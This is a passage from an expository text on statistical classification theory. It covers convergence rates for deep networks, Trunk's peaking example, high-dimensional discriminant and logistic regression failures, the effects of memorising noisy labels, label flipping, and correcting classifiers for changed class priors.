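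For example, the probability of a disease might depend on 16 measurements that combine in pairs into 8 scores, then 4, then 2, then 1. There are 16 features, but each function has only two inputs, so r = 2 and q = 3. Researchers make this assumption because many natural processes seem to build up from local interactions at successively larger scales.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the best possible rate under this assumption and the margin condition is

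n^(−γ(1+α)/((2+α)γ+r)), where γ = β × min(1, β)^q.

This is the rate for populations without a lower limit on the density, with r in place of d and γ in place of β. For α = β = 1 and r = 2, halving the guarantee takes 5.7 times as much data, whether there are 16 features or 16,000. The number of steps affects the rate only when β is below 1, because each further step then makes η rougher. With β = 1/2 and the four steps of the example, γ is 1/16, and halving the guarantee takes about 185,000 times as much data.

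Deep networks achieve this rate up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. The networks in the theorem use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Their depth grows as log n, and their width as a power of n that depends on α, β, q and r. The theorem applies to the network that exactly minimises the average hinge loss on the training sample among all networks of the prescribed size.

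Training by small steps does not necessarily find the network in the theorem, and a designer doesn't know the values of α, β, q and r that determine its size. The constant in front of the rate also depends on d, so a problem with 16,000 features may need many more cases than one with 16 to reach the same error rate. The theorem may explain why networks do well with many features, but only if real class probabilities have the structure it assumes.

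The paper also compares loss functions. With β = 1, r = 2 and no margin condition, its upper bound for the hinge loss shrinks as n^(−1/4), while Zhang and colleagues' earlier bound for the logistic loss shrinks as n^(−1/6). They attribute the difference to the fact that a network has to learn the exact values of η under the logistic loss but not under the hinge loss. Because both are upper bounds, the weaker one for the logistic loss does not prove that networks trained with it classify worse.

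The size of the input matters even less if the designer knows how the data arise. In *Minimax convergence rates of a binary plug-in type classification procedure* (Ella-Mintsa, 2026), each input is the whole path of a randomly moving quantity, which amounts to infinitely many features. The two classes differ only in the drift, a function that gives the average direction of movement at each position. The designer knows the strength of the random part and has to estimate only the drift, a function of one variable, for each class. The excess error then shrinks as n^(−2β/(2β+1)), apart from logarithmic factors, which is the Audibert–Tsybakov rate for a single feature with α = 1.

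### Closeness to the best rule in a limited family

There is a guarantee that needs no assumption about η, but it replaces the Bayes classifier with a less ambitious target. Suppose that the designer fixes M classifiers before seeing the data and then picks the one with the fewest training mistakes. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that the training error rate of any one of them differs from its true error rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens for at least one of the M classifiers is at most M times as large. With probability at least 95%, all M training error rates are therefore within

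ε = √(ln(40M) / (2n))

of the true ones. The chosen classifier's true error rate is then at most 2ε above that of the best of the M. Its training error rate may be too low by ε, and that of the best classifier too high by ε.

With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 cases, 2ε is 4.6 percentage points. With a million classifiers and the same number of cases, it is 5.9 points, because ε depends on M only through its logarithm. The bound holds for every population if the cases are i.i.d.

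Cesa-Bianchi explains that this does not contradict the impossibility results, because every classifier in the family is bad on the populations those proofs use. With 100,000 inputs labelled by coin toss, the best of 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance errs on about 49.5% of cases, so a guarantee of coming close to that error rate is of no use to the designer.

The excess error has two parts:

L(h) − L* = [L(h) − L(best in family)] + [L(best in family) − L*].

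The sample size and the size of the family limit how far the error of h can be above that of the best classifier in the family. The difference in error between the best in the family and the Bayes classifier depends on the population, and no sample can put a general limit on it. In the example with hours of study, a histogram with one cell can produce only two classifiers, always "pass" or always "fail". With 10,000 students, the bound puts the error of h within 3.0 points of the better one's, which is 9.7 points above the Bayes error. With four cells, there are 16 possible classifiers and the bound rises to 3.6 points, but the best of the 16 is the Bayes classifier.

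Families with infinitely many members, such as all straight lines in a plane, need a different measure of size. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs to which a family can assign classes in every possible combination. For straight lines in a plane it is 3. If some member of the family classifies perfectly, the best guarantee on the expected error rate that holds for all such populations is proportional to the VC dimension divided by n. If even the best member makes mistakes, the guaranteed limit on the gap between the chosen classifier's error rate and the best member's typically shrinks only as 1/√n. The family of all classifiers has an infinite VC dimension, and Devroye's result applies to it.

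Bousquet and colleagues asked how fast the error rate falls in each fixed population when the family contains a perfect classifier, or ones arbitrarily close to perfect. They proved that, apart from trivial families, only three answers are possible:

- an exponential decrease, as for any finite family;
- a decrease proportional to 1/n, as for the rules "answer 1 when x is at least t";
- arbitrarily slow convergence, as for the family of all classifiers.

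In the finite case, let ε now be the lowest error rate among the imperfect members. The probability that a given imperfect classifier makes no mistakes on n training cases is at most (1 − ε)^n, so the probability that at least one of them makes none is at most M(1 − ε)^n. For M = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and n = 300, this bound is about 0.0002. But a population with a smaller ε needs a larger sample, and the designer doesn't know ε. This is why the guarantee that covers all populations at once is much weaker than the curve for any single one.

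Both kinds of guarantee assume that the designer can find the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, which is NP-hard for linear classifiers. Smoothness helps because, if η has smoothness β with a known constant, a finite list of functions can approximate every possible η to within a distance ε. Audibert and Tsybakov choose from such a list the function whose plug-in rule makes the fewest training mistakes, and reach their rate without a lower limit on the density. The logarithm of the list's length grows as ε^(−d/β). With β = 1, halving ε multiplies this logarithm by 4 for two features and by about a million for 20.

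## Many features, few examples and memorised labels

Measuring another feature never increases the error rate for a designer who knows the class probabilities, but it can increase it a lot for one who has to estimate them, even if nobody chose the population to defeat the method. In 1979 G. V. Trunk published an example in which every feature carries some information about the class, yet the error rate of a classifier built from a fixed sample approaches that of a coin toss as the designer adds features.

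### Trunk's example

The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Feature i has mean μ_i = 1/√i in class +1 and −μ_i in class −1. The class means are two standard deviations apart for the first feature and a fifth of a standard deviation apart for the hundredth.

By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of class +1 are 2 Σ μ_i x_i, so the Bayes classifier answers +1 when Σ μ_i x_i is positive. For a case of class y, the quantity y Σ μ_i x_i is normal, and its mean and variance both equal

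H = Σ μ_i² = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d.

The classifier errs when this quantity is negative, which happens with probability Φ(−√H). H grows roughly as ln d, so the Bayes error approaches zero as d increases.

Now suppose that the designer knows everything except the μ_i and has n training cases. Multiplying a training input by its class y gives a vector with average μ whichever class the case belongs to. The natural estimate μ̂_i is the average of these products over the n cases, and it equals μ_i plus a random error with standard deviation 1/√n. The plug-in rule answers with the sign of Σ μ̂_i x_i, so it misclassifies a new case of class y when

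S = Σ μ̂_i (y x_i)

is negative. The two factors in each term are independent. Both have mean μ_i, and their variances are 1/n and 1. Their product therefore has mean μ_i² and variance μ_i² + μ_i²/n + 1/n. Adding up the d terms gives S a mean of H and a variance of (1 + 1/n)H + d/n. A sum of many independent terms is nearly normal, so

error rate ≈ Φ( −H / √((1 + 1/n)H + d/n) ).

| Features d | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Known means |
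|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 38% | 17.5% | 1.4% | 0.09% |

The normal approximation makes the figure for 10 features and 10 cases about 0.7 points too high, but it is close for 100 or more features. In every column with a finite n, the error rate falls and then rises as d grows, a pattern engineers call peaking. With more cases, the rise starts at a larger d, but it always happens, because H grows only as ln d while the noise term √(d/n) grows much faster.

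### How an informative feature does harm

The thousandth feature has a true weight of 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03. With 10 training cases, the estimated weight has a random error of about 0.32, ten times as large. The estimate has the wrong sign 46% of the time, and the feature then counts as evidence for the wrong class. The Bayes classifier gains accuracy from this feature because it uses the true weight. The harm comes from a rule that relies on a badly estimated weight as much as on a well-estimated one.

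Although one such feature hardly matters, thousands together do. With 10 cases, the formula's lowest error rate is 7.0%, at 23 features, where S has a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The next 9,977 features add 6.1 to the mean and about 1,004 to the variance, raising the mean to 9.8 and the standard deviation to 31.8.

The formula also shows when another feature is worth having. Adding a feature with true weight μ_i lowers the error rate approximately when

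μ_i² > (1/n) × H / ((1 + 1/n)H + 2d/n).

The right-hand side is always below 1/n, so a feature helps whenever its true weight is at least 1/√n, the typical estimation error. Somewhat weaker features help too. The estimated weight of the 23rd feature has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time, but including the feature still helps slightly.

### Estimating correlations

In Trunk's example, the designer of the classifier knows that the features are independent. In practice features are correlated. Fisher's linear discriminant, the classical method for two normal classes with a common covariance matrix, estimates all the correlations from the sample, and with 1,000 features there are 499,500 of them. 37steps' *Trunk's example*, a post on a pattern-recognition blog, applies this method to Trunk's classes with 25 cases per class. Fisher's rule does worse throughout than the rule that estimates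 only the means, and its error rate spikes at 50 features, where the number of features equals the total number of cases. Near that point the estimated covariance matrix is barely invertible, so its inverse gives very large weight to directions in which the sample happened to vary little.

Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, proved that this weakness is general. They considered all pairs of normal classes whose centres are at least a distance c apart, measured in a way that allows for the correlations, and looked at the worst case. If the number of features grows faster than the number of cases, the worst-case error rate of Fisher's rule approaches 1/2. The independence rule, which is naive Bayes for normal features, sets all the estimated correlations to zero. Its worst-case error rate approaches

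Φ( −c √K / (1 + K) ),

where K is the largest possible ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The Bayes error at distance c is Φ(−c/2), which the formula equals when K = 1, that is, when the features really are uncorrelated. If the Bayes error is 5%, the worst case for the independence rule is 11% with K = 5 and 28% with K = 30. Bickel and Levina put K at roughly 30 for a set of leukaemia data, on which the independence rule did much better than Fisher's.

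If every pair of features has the same positive correlation, K grows in proportion to the number of features, so the independence rule's worst-case error rate also approaches 1/2.

In Trunk's example, ignoring correlations was correct and the error rate still rose to 1/2. This is compatible with Bickel and Levina's result because they estimated each class mean by multiplying the average by a factor that falls towards zero for later features, and they assumed that the features come in a known order along which the class means shrink fast enough. Trunk's means shrink too slowly to satisfy this assumption.

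### Accumulated noise

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, analysed the independence rule with plain averages. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and let A be a quarter of the sum of the squared differences between the class averages. With n/2 training cases per class, their formula for the error rate becomes

Φ( −A / √(A + d/n) ).

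In Trunk's example A equals H, so this is Trunk's formula without the small 1/n term. To stay better than guessing as features are added, the total signal A must grow at least as fast as √(d/n). It cannot do this when only a few features are useful. According to *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), the signal stops growing once all the useful features are in, while the penalty for adding more continues to grow as √d. *Classification with many classes* (2015) extends the result to more than two classes, where every pair of class centres has to be far enough apart.

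Fan and Fan measured this effect in a simulation. They generated 4,500 features, about 90 of which differed between the classes, most of them weakly. They trained on 30 cases per class, tested on 400 new cases and repeated this 100 times. The independence rule misclassified 25.2% of test cases when it used all 4,500 features, and 1.3% when it used only a small number that looked best in the training data.

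Projecting the data onto one random direction instead gave an error rate of 49.9%. Methods that compress thousands of features into a few combinations therefore help only if those combinations give most of their weight to useful features.

### Logistic regression: inflated scores and wrong directions

Logistic regression does not assume independent features, and its model can be exactly right, but it fails in a similar way when the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 cases with 800 independent normal features. The true log-odds were a weighted sum of the features and had a standard deviation of √5 (about 2.24).

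The fitted weights scattered around 1.499 times the true weights, whereas textbook theory predicts that they scatter around the true weights themselves. The scatter was also wider than the standard formula predicts. In another simulation of the same size, the weight of an irrelevant feature had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the formula gave 2.66. Sur and Candès derived equations that predict both the factor of 1.499 and the wider scatter from d/n and the strength of the signal.

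The two errors have different consequences for decisions. Write s for the true log-odds of a new case. Under their theory, the fitted log-odds behave like

1.499 s + noise,

where the noise is independent of s and has a standard deviation of √(d/n) × 4.744 ≈ 2.12. The factor 1.499 makes the classifier overconfident. On its own it would turn a true probability of 0.90 into 0.96, but it would never change the sign of the score, so the answer would stay the same. The noise comes from weights that point in the wrong direction, and it does change answers.

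It follows from these figures that the fitted rule disagrees with the Bayes classifier on 18% of cases, mostly those near the decision boundary. Its error rate is 26.5%, compared with a Bayes error of 20.5%. The fitted probabilities are also worse than the factor of 1.499 alone would make them, because a high score is often partly due to chance. Among cases with a fitted probability of 0.95, only about 76% belong to class 1. Temperature scaling can correct the probabilities, but it does not reduce the 6 points of excess error.

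Doubling the sample to 8,000 cases, or ten per feature, reduces the inflation to 1.168 and the excess error to about 3 points. Many practitioners regard ten cases per feature as enough.

With fewer cases, some hyperplane may separate the two classes in the training sample. The cross-entropy then keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it and every fitted probability on the training sample tends to 0 or 1. This can happen by chance. If 100 cases are labelled by coin toss, the probability that a linear classifier can reproduce all the labels is about 2% with 40 adjustable weights and about 98% with 60.

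Thomas Cover proved in the 1960s that for coin-toss labels, the best weights stop existing when the ratio of features to cases, d/n, passes 1/2. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the threshold for normally distributed features that can carry information about the class. It falls as the signal gets stronger or the classes less balanced. When 90% of cases belong to one class and the features are useless, the threshold is 0.255. In their simulations with 4,000 cases, the best weights always existed when d/n was below 0.24 and never when it was above 0.28.

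### Selecting, shrinking and averaging

Feature selection discards the weights that cannot be estimated from the sample. Fan and Fan rank the features by their t-statistic (the difference between the two class averages divided by its estimated standard error) and keep the top m. They choose m by minimising an estimate of the error bound. In the simulation, their method kept about 30 of the 4,500 features on average and misclassified 1.5% of test cases.

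On a leukaemia dataset with 7,129 genes and only 38 training patients, the method kept 11 genes and misclassified 1 of 34 test patients. Nearest shrunken centroids kept 21 genes and misclassified 3. The difference in errors could easily be due to chance.

Feature selection also makes mistakes. With 30 cases per class, a useless feature has a t-statistic beyond ±2 about 5% of the time, so some 220 of the 4,410 useless features would pass that threshold. Raising the threshold to 4 admits only about one of them, but it also lowers the chance of keeping a useful feature whose class averages differ by half a standard deviation, from about 50% to about 3%. Fan and Fan's lowest error rate was 0.2% when they ranked the features by their true differences and 1.3% when they ranked them by t-statistics, because the useful features then had to be found in the same small sample.

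Shrinkage keeps every feature but pulls its weight towards zero. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any classification, so weak features have to shrink more than strong ones. In Trunk's example, a designer who knows that the squared weights fall as 1/i can multiply μ̂_i by n/(n + i), which gives the best estimate under a prior where μ_i has a variance of 1/i. With 10 cases, the same approximation as before then gives an error rate of 7.4% with 10 features, 5.2% with 100 and 4.9% with 10,000, so the peaking disappears. With 100 or 10,000 features, the shrunken rule also beats the best choice of cut-off, which has an error rate of 7.0%.

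This result depends on knowing the order of the features. 37steps objects that Trunk's example is unrealistic because a practitioner who knew the order would use it. If the features arrive in random order, the average error rate no longer has a peak, but it never gets as low as it did before the peak. Ranking the features by their performance on the training data reaches good error rates sooner, though a weak feature can look good by chance in any single sample.

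The third remedy is to average several classifiers, which works only for methods whose predictions change a lot from sample to sample. It does not help Trunk's rule, because averaging the estimates of μ from two halves of the 10 cases gives exactly the estimate from all 10. Averaging is much more useful for classifiers that follow individual training labels.

### Models that fit every training label

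Large neural networks, fully grown decision trees and the nearest-neighbour rule can all reproduce every training label, as logistic regression does when d/n is large. Statisticians call this interpolation. It need not do any harm if the input determines the class, but if the labels are noisy, the model also reproduces the noise.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested how such a model classifies new cases. They grouped the ten classes of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs into two, animals and objects. They then changed the label of each cat photograph to "object" with probability 30%, which made only 3% of all labels wrong. Finally, they trained a WideResNet, an image network, until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

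The Bayes classifier for these data labels every cat "animal", because that label has probability 0.7 for cats. The trained network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and classified the other animals almost normally, although its training labels were only "animal" and "object", not "cat".

The network therefore behaved like a random draw from P(y|x), although it always gives the same answer for a given photograph. If the test labels contain the same noise, such a classifier errs on 42% of cats, while the Bayes classifier, which chooses the most probable class, errs on 30%. Measured against the correct labels, their error rates on cats are 30% and zero.

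Other experiments showed the same pattern. Nakkiran and Bansal varied the proportion of flipped labels for one class, and the network's proportion of flipped answers rose steadily with the noise, whereas the Bayes classifier would have switched abruptly at 50%. Decision trees classifying DNA sequences also reproduced the noise in their training labels.

A similar effect appears without added noise. AlexNet, an older image network, chose the correct class out of 1,000 for only 56.5% of ImageNet photographs. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs in that collection, and the network labelled 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, though it often chose the wrong dogs.

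Nakkiran and Bansal turned this into a conjecture about any grouping of the inputs, such as cats, dogs and trucks, that the same training method could learn almost perfectly from the same number of cases. They proposed that within each group, an interpolating classifier gives each answer about as often as that label appears in the group's training data. As the conjecture implies, a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs did not confine its mistakes to cats.

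Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for the nearest-neighbour rule. The training photograph closest to a new cat is nearly always a cat, and 30% of the cats in the training sample have the label "object", so the rule labels about 30% of new cats "object". The evidence for neural networks is experimental, and Nakkiran and Bansal note that they cannot yet state exactly which classifiers and populations the conjecture covers.

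They also found that two classifiers trained on separate samples agree with each other about as often as each agrees with the true labels. Independent random draws from P(y|x) would do the same, because the true label is itself such a draw. The rate of agreement therefore estimates a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled cases. The match held only on average, not for individual photographs, and the estimate gets worse when the new cases differ from the training data.

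### When exact fitting is harmless

A classifier can fit every training label exactly without acting like a random draw on new cases. For example, a rule could give the recorded label for any input in the training sample and the majority label of the 100 nearest training cases for any other input. If the features vary continuously, a new input practically never coincides with a training input, so on new cases the rule is as accurate as the 100-neighbour vote.

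The harm done by memorising a wrong label depends on how many inputs that label affects. In this artificial rule, it affects a single point. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, it affects every input that is closer to the mislabelled case than to any other case, and together these regions cover a share of the inputs about equal to the share of wrong labels. In the experiment with cats, the network behaved much more like the nearest-neighbour rule than the artificial one.

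Exact fitting also does little harm when the labels are nearly certain. With two classes, as in the nearest-neighbour bound, a random draw is wrong at most twice as often as choosing the most probable class. The excess error is 12 points for the cats, whose labels are wrong 30% of the time, but would be less than 1 point if only 1% were wrong. A network that memorises its training data may therefore show no visible harm on a benchmark with almost no label noise, but the same network may do badly on ambiguous cases such as gray mail.

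### Early stopping and voting

Early stopping ends the training before the model has fitted every label. A linear model trained by gradient descent shows how this works. Suppose the training starts from zero weights and minimises the squared error with step size a. Along a direction in which the training inputs have a mean square of λ, the weight after t steps has reached the fraction

1 − (1 − aλ)^t

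of its final value. With a = 0.5, ten steps complete 99.9% of the fit in a direction with λ = 1 but only 5% in a direction with λ = 0.01. The model first learns patterns along which the inputs vary a lot, which many cases share. It needs the directions with little variation mainly to match individual labels, and these include the wrong ones.

However, some real patterns also lie in directions where the data vary little, and a model whose training stops early misses them. In Trunk's example every feature has almost the same variance, so training fits them all at about the same speed, and stopping early hardly changes the model's decisions.

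Nakkiran and Bansal trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. Early in training the network reproduced little of the noise. It reproduced more as training continued, to nearly the same extent on test images as on training images. In a kernel method, a smoothed relative of nearest neighbours, trained on the MNIST digits, penalising large weights had a similar effect to stopping training early. With a stronger penalty, the classifier fitted less of the noise and came closer to the Bayes classifier.

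A designer can choose the stopping point by holding back some labelled cases and measuring the error rate on them, though this leaves fewer for training. The held-back labels may be as noisy as the rest, but answering with the most probable recorded label still gives the lowest error rate on them, so choosing by this error rate still favours the right classifier.

Voting combines the answers of many classifiers without changing the classifiers themselves. If each one acts like an independent draw from P(y|x), the most frequent answer is the most probable class. For a cat whose label is "object" with probability 0.3, a single classifier answers "object" 30% of the time, a majority vote of 5 does so 16% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 does so 2% of the time. Nakkiran and Bansal found that groups of networks, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and k nearest neighbours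 all came much closer to the Bayes classifier than their individual members did.

These calculations assume that each classifier has its own training sample. A designer usually has only one sample, and dividing it among 25 classifiers would leave each with 4% of the data. The usual substitute is bagging, which resamples the same data, but the size of the resamples matters. A resample as large as the original sample, drawn with replacement, contains any particular case with a probability of about 63%. More than half of the resamples therefore include the nearest neighbour of a new input, so its label wins the vote even if it is wrong, and bagging gives the same prediction as the nearest-neighbour rule applied once to the full sample.

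Smaller resamples do help. If each contains a random tenth of the data, the nearest case decides 10% of the votes, the next nearest 9%, and so on. This is a weighted vote among roughly 19 effective neighbours, and it would give the less probable answer for the mislabelled cats less than 4% of the time, but it relies on cases farther from the new input.

Random starting weights alone can also make networks differ. In some of Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, voting among networks trained on the same data from different starting weights worked about as well as voting among networks trained on separate data. Training and running 25 networks takes 25 times the computation of one.

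Neither remedy separates wrong labels from right ones. If 60% of the cats in the training sample were labelled "object", a network stopped early or a large vote would tend towards predicting "object" for every cat, because that would be the most probable label for a cat in the data.

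## Training data that differ from the cases to be classified

More training data bring the estimates closer to the class probabilities in the population that the data came from. But accurate classification depends on the probabilities for the cases to be classified. The two can differ because some training cases were labelled with the wrong class, some classes have become more common, the inputs are different, or the same input now indicates a different class.

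Write η̃(x) for the probability that a training case with input x has the label 1, and η(x) for the probability that a future case with that input belongs to class 1. If the training data cover all future inputs, a consistent rule eventually answers according to η̃. The identity for the excess error then shows what remains with unlimited data:

excess error = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{η̃(X) and η(X) are on different sides of 1/2} ].

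The classification error is an average over future cases. The probabilities of the classes given a case's features can therefore all be different in the training data without doing lasting harm, as long as the more probable class is the same for every set of features.

### Labels flipped at random

Suppose that each label is wrong with the same probability ρ, whatever the input and the true class. A training case has the label 1 if it belongs to class 1 and kept its label, or belongs to class 0 and lost it, so

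η̃ = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ.

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(η − 1/2). If ρ is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so η̃ and η are on the same side of 1/2 and the most probable class stays the same. With K classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, the same holds as long as ρ is below 1 − 1/K. With ten classes, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong.

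The flips do make the decision harder to learn, because they bring the probabilities closer to 1/2. The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so ρ = 0.2 requires 2.8 times as many labels and ρ = 0.4 requires 25 times as many. In group B of the e-mail example, flipping 20% of the labels lowers the probability of the label "spam" from 0.60 to 0.56, and a majority vote then needs about 290 labels to be as reliable as it was with 101 unflipped labels.

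Random flips also make any threshold other than 1/2 incorrect. With ρ = 0.2, η̃ never exceeds 0.8, so a filter that deletes a message only when its estimate is above 0.9 would delete nothing. The designer would have to lower the threshold to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74, which requires knowing ρ.

### Labels flipped in one direction

When one class is mislabelled more often than the other, the wrong labels cause errors that remain however much data is collected. Suppose that 30% of spam messages are labelled "not spam", perhaps because users delete them without reporting them, and that every good message is labelled correctly. If a message has probability η of being spam, its probability of being labelled spam is η̃ = 0.7η, which exceeds 1/2 only when η is above 0.714. With enough data, a rule trained on these labels will therefore classify messages with η between 0.5 and 0.714 as "not spam", although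 they are more likely to be spam.

Group B is in this range, because its recorded probability of spam is 0.42. A majority vote among its labels gives the right answer about 21% of the time with 25 labels, 5% with 101 and almost never with thousands. The filter's error rate ends up at 24.5% instead of 18.5%.

A test set with the same labelling mistakes would hide the problem. On such a test set, the filter that labels only group A "spam" errs on 32.2% of messages and the true Bayes classifier errs on 37.0%, so a designer who trusted the test would choose the worse filter. If labels are instead flipped with the same probability ρ < 1/2 in both directions, a classifier with true error rate L has an average measured error rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L, so the better classifier still gets the better score on average.

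How bad can it get? Let a be the proportion of class 0 cases with the label 1, and b the proportion of class 1 cases with the label 0, both below 1/2. Then η̃ = a + (1 − a − b)η, and the rule switches its answer at η = (1/2 − a)/(1 − a − b) instead of 1/2. The harm relative to the best answer is greatest right next to this point, where the rule errs (1 − 2a)/(1 − 2b) times as often as the Bayes classifier if b is the larger proportion. With unlimited data, therefore,

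error rate ≤ L* × (1 + 2|a − b| / (1 − 2 max(a, b))).

For a = 0 and b = 0.3, the factor is 2.5. If the input determines the class, L* is zero and one-sided flips do no lasting harm. If a equals b, the factor is 1, as with random flips.

A designer who knows a and b can correct for the labelling errors by comparing η̃ with (1 + a − b)/2, which is 0.35 in the spam example. The recorded labels alone aren't enough to work out a and b, but the designer can estimate them by having a random sample checked carefully. If the checkers find 400 true spam messages in the sample, the proportion of these that were wrongly labelled estimates b with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points.

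### Errors that depend on the input

Annotators make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. They may also see less than the classifier does, or something different. Ushio and colleagues point this out for CIFAR-10H, whose annotators judged only downsized images.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, analysed errors that can depend on the input in any way. For two classes, they measure how much a recorded label reveals about the true one by the ratio

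(η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2),

or zero if this is negative. Random flips give the ratio 1 − 2ρ at every input. The ratio is zero wherever the recorded labels favour the wrong class. Suppose a designer knows only that the ratio exceeds some positive κ for all but a share ε of the population. Zhu and colleagues proved that for every learning method there is a population of this kind in which the expected excess error is at least

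ε(K − 1)/K + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n).

Only the second term shrinks to zero as the sample grows. With two classes and ε = 10%, no amount of data guarantees an excess error below 5 percentage points.

Different populations can produce the same recorded labels. If 42% of the labels in group B are "spam", the true proportion may be 42% with no labelling errors, or 60% with 30% of the spam wrongly labelled "not spam". The most probable class for the group is "not spam" in the first case and "spam" in the second.

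Zhu and colleagues also proved that ignoring the label errors is close to the best possible strategy in this worst case. Choosing the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the recorded labels gives an excess error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks with n, if the family of classifiers contains the best one for those labels. This result applies to designers who know nothing else about the label errors. A designer who knows that 30% of spam labels are missing can do better by lowering the threshold to 0.35.

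### Text classifiers trained on wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the effect of both kinds of error on Laya, a network with about 395 million weights that reads a message and a list of options and gives each option a probability. They replaced some of the labels on 2,818 training messages written by a language model, such as support requests that each belong to one of twelve topics. They then trained the network and tested it on 1,065 other messages whose labels they had not changed.

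| Wrong training labels | Accuracy of Laya | Accuracy of a word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10%, random option | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20%, random option | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40%, random option | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20%, the most easily confused option | 79.4% | 75.8% |

In the last row, each wrong label was the option that networks trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one. These errors lowered Laya's score by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as the same number of random errors did. The formulas for η̃ suggest why. Suppose a message is about logging in with probability 0.55 and about passwords with probability 0.45. If a fifth of the "login" labels become "password" and a fifth of the "password" labels become a third topic, the recorded probabilities are 0.44 for "login" and 0.47 for "password", so the most probable class changes. Random errors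 don't change the most probable class, so the losses they cause must come from the limited sample or the training method.

The network's average confidence fell roughly as the formula for random flips predicts. It was about 93.5% after training on clean labels, so the formula implies about 75% with a fifth of the labels wrong and 57% with two-fifths wrong. The measured values were 71% and 54%. The network became underconfident because it reproduced the uncertainty of the recorded labels, which was greater than that of the clean test labels.

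Khan and Misri trained only one network for each kind of error, though four networks trained on clean labels differed by only about 0.1 points. They also chose the easily confused options from results on the test messages, which may exaggerate the damage in the last row.

Wrong training labels can also make generative language models less accurate. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three of them to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative after reversing some of the training labels. With 20% reversed, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.7 points. With 40% reversed, it fell from 91% to 76% for GPT-2, from 94% to 58% for Qwen2 and from 94% to 85% for Llama-2. In theory, reversing 40% of the labels causes no loss with unlimited data, since 40% is below 1/2, but the theory also implies that the models would need about 25 times as much data. Llama-2 did slightly better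 with 30% reversed than with none, which suggests that single runs vary by at least about a point. Typing errors in up to 40% of the training reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point.

### Changed class priors

Even correctly labelled training data can mislead if the classes occur in different proportions in the cases to be classified. Medical researchers often recruit as many sick people as healthy ones, although the disease may be rare. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe how to correct a classifier for such a difference.

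Suppose that the class priors change from π_k to π′_k, and that the inputs within each class keep the same distribution: sick people have the same symptoms as before, but there are fewer of them. Bayes' theorem, solved for the class-conditional distribution, gives

p(x|k) = P(k|x) p(x) / π_k in the training population, and

p(x|k) = P′(k|x) p′(x) / π′_k in the new one.

The two left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides are too. The factor p(x)/p′(x) is the same for every class, which leaves

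P′(k | x) ∝ P(k | x) × π′_k / π_k.

Dividing by the sum over the classes makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A classifier trained on a balanced sample might give a patient a probability of 0.8 of having a disease that affects 5% of future patients. Multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its future frequency to its training frequency gives 0.8 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.08 for "sick" and 0.2 × 0.95/0.5 = 0.38 for "healthy". The corrected probability of disease is therefore 0.08/0.46 ≈ 0.17, and the most probable class changes from "sick" to "healthy". Only patients with an original score above 0.95 are more likely to be sick than healthy. This correction differs from Friedman's threshold shift, which compensated for overly large neighbourhoods when the priors had not changed.

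More training data from the balanced sample would not help, because they would still give 0.8. The correction needs only one number per class and no retraining.

### Estimating the new priors without labels

The new priors may be unknown, but the inputs of the new cases contain information about them. Saerens and colleagues estimate the priors from unlabelled cases in repeated steps:

1. Start with the class priors of the training sample.
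2. Correct the probabilities of every new case, using the current priors.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over the new cases, and take the averages as the new priors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the priors stop changing.

The earlier test is positive for 80% of the sick and 4% of the healthy. If the designer trained on equal numbers of both, the estimated proportion of sick patients starts at 50%. If 1% of the new patients are sick, 4.76% of all new patients test positive. The estimate then falls to 21%, 9% and 5% in the first three rounds, and eventually reaches 1%.

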